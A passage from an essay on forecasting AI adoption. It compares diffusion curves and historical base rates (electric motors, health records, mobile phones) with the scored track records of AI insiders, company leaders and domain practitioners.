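With those averages, if 10 wards out of 100 already use the system, about 6 more will start this year ((0.03 + 0.38 × 0.1) × 90). If a national purchasing programme raised p to 0.2, about 21 would start. With p at zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve and q takes the place of r. Splitting the speed into p and q helps in interviews, because a hospital manager may not know T but will know whether hospitals in her region copy each other or wait for the ministry to tell them.

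### Why early figures settle so little

The early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost the same whatever its ceiling, so a curve fitted to the first few years of use is a poor substitute for data on how past technologies spread.

Two hypothetical tools each have 1% of potential users today. Everyone will eventually use the universal tool, which takes 10 years to go from 10% to 90% of potential users. Only a fifth of them will ever use the niche tool, which takes about 9 years to go from 10% to 90% of that lower ceiling. After one year the universal tool has 1.54% and the niche tool 1.57%. After two years they have 2.37% and 2.42%, and after three years both have 3.64%. At these levels, a survey of 1,000 people has a standard error of about half a percentage point, more than ten times the largest gap between the tools in the first three years. After ten years, the universal tool has 45%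 and the niche tool 17%.

The speed is nearly as hard to estimate. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds 2% using a tool this year and a new survey finds 3% next year. If those figures were exact, the climb would take about 11 years. If the true figures were 2.3% and 2.7%, it would take 27 years, and if they were 1.7% and 3.3%, it would take six and a half. All of these percentages are within one standard error of what the surveys found.

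So forecasters have to estimate the ceiling and the speed from something other than the tool's early sales. Practitioners can help with the ceiling, for example by counting the wards that have electronic records an AI system could write into. For the speed, the best starting point is how long similar technologies took to spread.

### How long earlier technologies took

Economists often cite the electric motor. The economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), put electric motors at less than 5% of the power capacity driving machines in US factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. The share was just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) puts the 1929 share at 78%, 45 years after a factory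 first used an electric motor. If the share followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, it took roughly 30 to 36 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

Electric motors worked well long before 1919, but existing factory buildings slowed their adoption. A typical older factory ran on a single steam engine or water wheel that turned long overhead shafts, with belts carrying the power down to each machine. Owners first put in electric motors that each turned a section of the old shafting. The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor, because the factory could then be a light, single-storey building with machines laid out in the order of the work. Few owners would scrap a serviceable plant for these gains, so they waited until they were building a new one. Grid electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914.

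Productivity lagged even further behind. David and Wright report that US manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than its labour and capital inputs for about three decades, then more than 5% a year faster from 1919 to 1929. They attribute the acceleration partly to electricity and partly to changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, real hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and factories were reorganising how they hired and kept workers. Forecasters may therefore need to include a separate lag between adoption and impact, but this history doesn't show how much of the 1920s productivity growth came from electric motors.

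*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers a wider sample of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Nobody recorded the adoption dates, so Comin and Hobijn inferred them from the shape of each country's usage curve. For instance, inventors in the US patented a steamboat in 1788, and the later growth of the merchant fleet fits adoption in 1813, 25 years later.

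An average lag of 45 years is a poor base rate for any one technology because lags vary so much. In their 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn give an average of 47 years, a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39. Half the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for only 18%, so the choice of comparison technologies matters more than the choice of country.

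The lags have also been shrinking for two centuries, by 4.3 years for every decade later that a technology was invented. That trend can't continue much longer. Singapore and Hong Kong adopted the internet seven years after its invention, so on the same trend their lag for a technology invented two decades later would be negative.

The arrival lag for generative AI is close to zero, since in most countries anyone with a phone and an internet connection could try ChatGPT in its first week. How much people use a technology after it arrives still varies. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri fitted one common curve to 25 technologies in 139 countries, shifting it later for countries where a technology came late and down for countries that used less of it. They found that the gap between rich and poor countries in when they adopted technologies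 narrowed over time, while the gap in how much they used them widened, so quick arrival is weak evidence of heavy use.

### Savings that didn't appear and phones that did

In 2005, researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated that electronic health records could eventually save the US more than $81 billion a year (Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?*). About $77 billion of this would come from efficiency, mostly shorter hospital stays and less administrative work for nurses, and the rest from fewer harmful drug errors. The researchers assumed that 90% of providers would have the systems after 15 years.

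By 2013, there was little sign of the expected savings. In *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*, RAND's own Kellermann and Jones (2013) judged that quality and efficiency had improved only marginally, if at all. Annual health spending had risen from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion, but that increase alone proves little because nobody knows what spending would have been without the new records.

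They described three obstacles. Competing vendors' systems couldn't exchange records, doctors found the software hard to use, and most doctors and hospitals still earned a fee for each service, so providing fewer services reduced their income. Hillestad and colleagues had foreseen the payment problem, writing that providers would pay for the systems while insurers and Medicare, the federal programme for older people, collected most of the savings. They had also defined their estimate as what could happen if providers adopted connected systems widely and used them effectively. It was a conditional forecast, in the previous section's terms, and nobody had put a probability on the condition.

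The method also favoured a high estimate. When earlier studies had found no benefit from electronic records, Hillestad and colleagues mostly blamed poor implementation. But many hospitals were going to implement them poorly, and people close to hospitals said so at the time. Other papers in the same journal issue questioned the estimate, including one by James Walker, chief medical information officer of the Geisinger health system (Nextgov, *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year*, 2005).

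Kellermann and Jones partly blamed slow adoption, citing figures that 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals had at least a basic system. Adoption was already rising, however. Congress had voted subsidies in 2009, and the federal office for health information technology counted 28% of hospitals with a basic system in 2011 and 84% in 2015. Basic systems fall short of the connected ones that RAND had assumed, but adoption was roughly on schedule. The forecast was wrong about how much each system would save, an error that a forecaster who checked only the adoption curve would have missed.

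The best-known forecast that was too low was about mobile phones. In the early 1980s, someone told the telephone company AT&T that there would be 900,000 users in 2000. The US regulator, the FCC, counted 109.5 million American subscribers in December 2000, about 120 times as many. The country had passed a million subscribers less than four years after the first commercial service opened in October 1983, according to the trade paper RCR Wireless.

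It is unclear who made the forecast. The marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia, writing about a decade later, attribute it to AT&T's Bell Labs and say it was for the US. The newsletter So What?, in *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, attributes it to the consultants McKinsey and says it covered the whole world, which would make the error much larger. According to LittleSis' *McCaw Cellular*, the telecoms entrepreneur Craig McCaw came across an AT&T document with the US figure in 1981. All three sources give the figure as 900,000, but none reproduces the original forecast, so its reasoning is hard to check.

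If the McKinsey version is right, the forecasters worried about heavy handsets and short battery life, which were real problems at the time, but didn't account for how fast those problems would shrink. Sheth and Sisodia put the price of a handheld phone at about $4,000 in the early 1980s and under $100 a decade later, when many operators gave phones away to win subscribers. The weight of a typical phone more than halved between 1992 and 1994. Practitioners make the same mistake if they judge AI by the tool they last used.

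Extending the early growth would instead have produced a forecast that was far too high. Anderson (1995) testified in *Competition in the Mobile Communications Industry* that the US had 340,000 subscribers in 1985 and 5.3 million in 1990. Another ten years of growth at that rate would have brought the total to 1.3 billion in 2000, more than four times the US population.

### What happens when someone scores a whole collection

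Famous forecasting failures, such as those about health records and driverless-car deadlines, are remembered because they were wrong, so they don't show how often technology forecasts fail. Measuring that requires scoring a whole set of forecasts, both good and bad.

Albright (2002), *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, examined 100 innovations that a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed as very likely before the end of the twentieth century. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and on time, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident overall. But about 80% of their forecasts about computers and communications were right.

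Two later studies had similar results. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, scored forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They rated overall accuracy as quite high, and forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why.

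Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only time horizon and method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, predicted dates more accurately than expert judgment did, but expert forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that happened. For the nursing question, this suggests asking people whether wards will ever adopt the system and relying more on trend curves to estimate when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so there is no standard correction to apply.

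These results are encouraging for forecasts of what AI will be able to do with information, and less so for forecasts about robots. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts of impact, because most of the scored forecasts were about whether a technology would exist or work. The RAND estimate would have passed that test, since hospitals did get electronic records.

### Where AI stands now

The case for treating AI like earlier technologies depends heavily on what counts as using AI. Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026, and half used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023 (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026). *AI at Work, Quantified* points out that this half includes anyone who used it at least a few times in the year. Only 28% used it at least a few times a week, including 13% who used it every day.

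The gap is wider at the level of occupations and tasks. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a nationally representative survey to measure what share of the people in each occupation, and of those doing each task, use generative AI for that work. More than 80% of occupations and more than 40% of tasks have at least a fifth of workers using it, but only 40% of occupations and under 3% of tasks have at least half. The researchers call this adoption widespread but shallow. They also found that use differs widely among people who do very similar work, which an insider looking only at what the model can do would not predict.

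Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on how the survey question is worded and how firms are weighted. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function instead of only in producing goods and services (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). On the new question, it rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 40.7% (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). According to TechInformed, the adoption rate can be 18% when every firm counts equally and 78% when firms are weighted by employment, because large employers adopt first.

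Use inside those firms can be light. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7%, while employees expected it to increase jobs by 0.5%. In the Census survey covering November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported no change in employment from AI, and Tabarrok notes that the rest split about evenly between more jobs and fewer.

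Figures on first use suggest that AI has spread as fast as the fastest technologies on record, or faster. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that nearly 40% of working-age Americans had used generative AI about two years after ChatGPT's launch, compared with about 20% for the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic and about 20% for PCs three years after the first mass-market model. At work, generative AI had spread about as fast as PCs. But an early PC cost thousands of dollars, while ChatGPT was free on devices that people already owned, so generative AI's high rate of first use partly reflects how little it cost to try.

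Regular use in a hospital is different because somebody has to connect the system to the records, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Similar work slowed the adoption of electric motors and electronic health records. AI may do some of this work itself, as people who expect fast change argue, and this becomes more plausible the further ahead the forecast looks. A sensible forecast starts from how fast older technologies spread, then asks insiders to explain why AI would overcome each obstacle faster.

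The table converts figures from this section into the time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90%, assuming a ceiling of 100% in each case. The last column applies each of these speeds to wards that start from 3% today.

| Case | Share using it | Climb | Wards after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of US factory power | Just over 50% in 1919, 78% in 1929 | 36 years | 4% |
| Mobile phones, US subscribers per head | 2% in 1990, 39% in 2000 | 13 years | 8% |
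| Basic electronic records, US hospitals, with subsidies | 28% in 2011, 84% in 2015 | 7 years | 18% |
| Any use of AI at work, US employees | 21% in mid-2023, 50% in February 2026 | 9 years | 12% |
| Any use of AI, US firms, new question | 17.3% in November 2025, 24.6% in October 2026 | 9 years | 12% |
| Work hours that generative AI assists, median expert forecast | 4% in late 2024, 18% in 2030 | 15 years | 7% |

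The older Census question also gives about nine years. The agreement on any use is less reliable than it looks because all the estimates assume that everyone will eventually use AI. If only half of US firms ever do, the latest Census figures imply a six-year climb instead, with 47% of firms using AI in October 2030 rather than 71%. Surveys also conflict. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* cites one by Hartley and colleagues in which use of generative AI for work fell. The last row is a forecast by Murphy and colleagues' expert panel, so it serves only as a check. It suggests that these experts expect heavy use to grow more slowly than first use has.

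Going from 3% of wards to half of them in three years would take a climb of less than four years, almost twice as fast as that of subsidised health records. With 3% as the starting point, the invented 50% chance was therefore far too high. An insider who still defends it has to explain why this system would spread so much faster. The quality of the model isn't enough of a reason, since factory motors were good too, but a ministry order to every hospital might be. A practitioner who expects 4% of wards in 2029 is predicting a spread as slow as that of the motors, and should be able to name an obstacle comparable to the old buildings that held them back.

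## Checking the record of AI insiders

A forecaster can start from a base rate, but AI insiders will often argue for moving far from it. How far to follow them depends partly on how accurate their earlier forecasts were, and many of those can now be checked. Forecasts of capability and impact need separate scores, because someone can be good at predicting what AI will be able to do but poor at predicting what it will change.

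### Benchmarks in 2025

Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to general readers, invited people to forecast where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI later compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Most of the 421 respondents came through posts on X and the site's newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less, so the sample represents junior insiders and keen followers more than senior lab staff. The respondents were also bullish about AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

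Five questions asked for the best score any AI would reach on a benchmark by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
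| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year in which some scores doubled or tripled and the FrontierMath score rose twentyfold. The largest error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Based on the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI suspects that some respondents reasoned from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend. Others thought labs would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because they might bring scrutiny. Even people close to AI were wrong about what companies would announce, which takes a different skill to forecast than what their models can do.

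The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. Shortly before Christmas 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The overall median fell between the two.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, 87%, 87%, 70%, 86% and 77% of these ranges contained it, an average of 81%. This is excellent calibration, but only 127 to 149 people gave usable ranges for each benchmark, and they were probably the more careful respondents.

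Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### A tournament from 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows forecasts to be checked over more than one year. In 2022, it asked 169 specialists and superforecasters 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the 38 questions that had outcomes by 2025. Four of them were about AI, and the table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

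| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no event, the experts have a Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than either group. The experts were clearly less wrong than the superforecasters, but all four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one test than four.

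The climate questions help explain why. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, specialists expected technology to move faster than superforecasters did. Their forecasts were less wrong than the superforecasters' on AI but more wrong on climate, so the AI result may reflect a general optimism among specialists that happened to be more accurate for AI.

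Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual, but it didn't clearly beat the trend formula. An insider who forecasts a quantity with a long published history should therefore give a reason for departing from the trend.

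### Researchers who expected less

The experts in that tournament had chosen to spend time debating the future. Wider samples of AI researchers have done worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in 2021 and again for 2023. AI experts "underpredicted progress even more". For example, they had thought it would take years for AI to write a high-school history essay. Generalists beat insiders in this comparison but lost to them in the tournament, probably in part because the two comparisons drew on different kinds of experts.

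The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

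People who followed AI closely did little better. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but surveys of researchers tend to hide forecasts like his because they report the median.

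### The panel since 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Murphy and colleagues set up, asks new questions every month, so its errors show how accurate insiders' recent forecasts have been. In late 2025, the median expert's forecast for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than forecast (Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*).

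The miss is real but smaller than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out. The leading models had each solved one when the experts answered, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the median expert had in effect forecast that the best model would go from one problem to two. Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems.

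AI has also progressed faster than forecast on other questions. In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to finish with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AI could manage tasks of an hour and a half when the survey opened. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. On FrontierMath, Todd was more bullish than most of the panel when he forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI passed 32% in 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

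Todd blames two habits for his own errors. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also measured gains in percentage points when he should have measured them as proportions. When a benchmark improves at a steady proportional rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first and expects another two points will guess far too low. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

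The panel has modestly raised its expectations of AI's effect on society. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it rated the likely effect by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of all those who answered twice, including the public, stayed within one level of their first answer. Such small changes are reasonable only if they think benchmark scores are weak evidence of AI's effects on society.

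The panel found that its categories of expert differ little, but only 20 of its 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. That is too few to show whether people who see unreleased models forecast any better.

### Revenue, public concern and official action

The AI Digest respondents also forecast some effects of AI in the world, but much less accurately. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained that figure.

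Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave respondents a revenue figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Respondents had allowed for 3.4-fold growth, which would have given almost $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The other half came from faster growth than they expected, as revenue grew nearly fivefold in one year. Epoch AI found that many respondents had extended trends of twofold or threefold annual growth.

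Later revenue forecasts have also been too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion across the frontier companies, may turn out too high.

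The AI Digest respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion, overestimating how much it would change. About 0.45% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem in 2024. Respondents expected 2% by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. A few predicted more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety worries would alarm people. Epoch AI's reviewer compares this with economists' common complaint that technologists overestimate the importance of their own technology.

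A third group of questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Their Brier score was 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. On weapons, respondents rightly doubted that a model would invent a new kind of threat, but the rating could also rise if a model gave real help to people with basic training, and they hadn't expected that.

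A forecast about governments can miss relevant events because of how the question is worded. In its survey of May and June 2026, the panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order did not count because both models were already on the market (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The forecast therefore only partly answers whether governments will intervene.

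Most of the panel expected 4% of work to be AI-assisted at the end of 2025, roughly the level of late 2024. According to Todd, the actual share was 5.7%. If use follows a logistic curve, growth at that pace would take it from 10% to 90% in about 14 years, close to the 15 years that the panel's forecast for 2030 implies. So the experts underestimated growth over the next twelve months, but their longer-range forecast still looks about right.

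Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. This is weak evidence of skill, because forecasts of little change over a year or two are usually correct.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same split in one forecast. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, later a lead writer of *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He correctly predicted that chatbots would become models that write notes to themselves and then agents, and he came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. His predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. Nardo argues that people earned their reputation for forecasting AI by extending technical trends, and that this method breaks down as politics and the economy come to matter more. The best forecasters of benchmark results may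 therefore have no advantage in predicting whether a parliament will pass a bill.

### What company leaders said

Leaders of AI companies make the boldest and best-known predictions, often in interviews. People tend to repeat these predictions without the original qualifications, so the exact words matter when scoring them.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the first claim as missed. That is fair for software as a whole, because AI was writing nowhere near 90% of the world's code by September 2025. In October Amodei said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He hadn't limited it to them in March, so it failed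 as stated, although it did describe what was happening at the places he knew best.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The ledger scores this as a miss too, but "may" commits Altman to very little. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Nobody can give that forecast a Brier score, because it includes neither a probability nor a way to test whether it came true.

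By September 2026, the ledger had settled five of its eleven predictions. Four were wrong, including Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists, and the one correct prediction was of an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. This 20% success rate may not reflect insiders' forecasts in general, because the ledger's stated aim is to log the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the extreme ones.

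Todd's assessment is more favorable. He says that anyone who had read a company leader's "within six months" as "within six to eighteen months" would have done well, and he estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. His assessment fits Amodei's claim about code reasonably well. But Todd was scoring the past 18 months, and mostly capabilities. Several of the leaders' largest claims about effects remain unresolved. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while the median expert on the panel expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030.

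Tesla and Ford missed their earlier deadlines for driverless cars. In 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Also in 2016, Ford promised a fully autonomous car in commercial ride-hailing by 2021, but in 2022 it closed the venture that was developing the technology. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" the next year, while acknowledging that regulators wouldn't approve them everywhere. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, in one part of Austin, with a small number of cars and an employee in each.

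Driverless cars did arrive. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by late 2025 it was also carrying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. A prediction that cars would drive themselves somewhere by 2020 would have been right. But driverless cars made only 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. Each new city needs mapping, vehicles, depots and permission, and the cost of these doesn't fall the way the cost of copying a language model does.

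Experts have not become noticeably more cautious about driverless cars. The panel's median expert expects them to make 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the public expects 12% and superforecasters 8%. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the experts' figure implies that the share will rise from 10% to 90% in about six years, faster than US hospitals adopted subsidised electronic health records. The superforecasters' figure implies between seven and eight years. Robotaxis are a good test of insiders' judgment about a physical service, and these forecasts can be checked in four years.

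### Which jobs machines could do

The most famous insider forecast about work is *The Future of Employment*, by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne. At a 2013 workshop at Oxford, machine-learning researchers labeled 70 occupations they felt sure about as automatable or not, based on whether computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks, given enough data. Frey and Osborne trained a statistical model on those labels, using measures such as how much originality or manual dexterity each job needs, and applied it to 702 occupations. They estimated that 47% of US employment was in jobs at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two".

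The insiders had answered a question about capability, but readers took the result as a forecast of impact. Frey has replied to critics that the 47% figure measured the share of jobs exposed to automation, not the share that would disappear. The labels don't account for wages, regulation or whether employers would want the machines, so they cover only the first of the five steps in the nursing example.

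Early employment data do not support the popular reading of Frey and Osborne's risk scores. *Behind the Headline Number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) compared the scores with changes in US employment after 2013 and found that they explained very little of which occupations grew or shrank. The test covers only the first few years of a two-decade forecast that runs until 2033. Still, if the scores had any bearing on jobs, some effect should have appeared in that time, and a planner who had closed training courses because of them would have seen little benefit.

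Other insiders were more careful. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, asked more than 300 experts in AI and robotics and about 500 non-experts which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation (*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 2017). The experts thought fewer occupations were at risk than the non-experts did. They also expected human-level machines decades later, and that forecast now looks too late.

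Insiders' answers about jobs also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The 2,778 researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the same chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close together. Some of the 69-year gap may arise because respondents think about obstacles to adoption when asked about occupations and about what models can do when asked about tasks, although both questions asked what was feasible. Anyone who uses such a survey to forecast jobs has to choose between the two dates, and the choice could shift the forecast by decades.

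### How the errors differ by type of question

Since 2021, insiders have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do with text, code and mathematics. Their forecasts were close for 2025, when they were looking a year ahead and could extend a recent trend in scores, but far too low at longer horizons and for research mathematics. Lowering an insider's near-term capability forecast to correct for hype would therefore have made it less accurate. However, all of these forecasts come from one unusually fast period. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and adjusting his forecast to correct for excessive caution would have made it even less accurate.

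Insiders have erred in both directions about AI's effects. They expected too little revenue and too much public alarm, and executives expected robotaxis far too soon. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do worse on effects because they have less good data to extrapolate. That may explain the error on public concern, but revenue had a published history and the forecasts were still off by half. The number of people who have to agree before a change can happen may be a better guide to these errors. A customer can start paying for a chatbot in a minute, so revenue could grow almost fivefold in a year, while a driverless taxi needs a permit and a depot. Revenue also measures spending rather than results, and most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had yet to see results.

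In the nursing example, this record supports the insider's 90% for a system that makes no more errors than nurses by the end of 2027. The question concerns text, the date is close, and past errors on such questions suggest leaving the figure alone or raising it slightly. The record doesn't support the same person's forecast of how many wards will use the system in 2029. That question resembles the robotaxi one, because hospitals have to approve, buy and install something. Todd's rule of stretching six months to eighteen doesn't help there either, since Musk predicted robotaxis in one year and they took six, and Tesla then started with a handful of cars.

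## Checking the record of domain practitioners

The record of AI insiders supports their near-term forecasts of what models will do, but not their forecasts of how quickly a sector will adopt a tool. Practitioners are the obvious people to ask about adoption, but their record needs checking too. Researchers have scored far fewer forecasts by practitioners than by insiders, so much of the evidence comes from specialists in politics, energy and biology.

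### When experience makes people good judges

Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose quick decisions usually worked, while Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors that professionals make. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that experience produces reliable judgment under two conditions. A person's surroundings have to be regular enough to offer dependable clues about what is coming, and the person needs enough chances to learn those clues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that researchers since the 1990s have similarly agreed that expertise develops only under particular conditions.

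Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some can tell when an infant is developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests come back positive. They couldn't at first explain how they knew, but interviewers identified a set of signs by asking them about specific cases, and some of these signs were new to the medical literature. The signs recur from infant to infant, and the nurses soon learn whether they were right. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

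People who are good at one kind of question may not be good at another, even within the same job. In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations whose members judge well, such as test pilots and livestock judges, and others whose members judge badly, such as stockbrokers and personnel selectors. Nurses, doctors and auditors were on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm.

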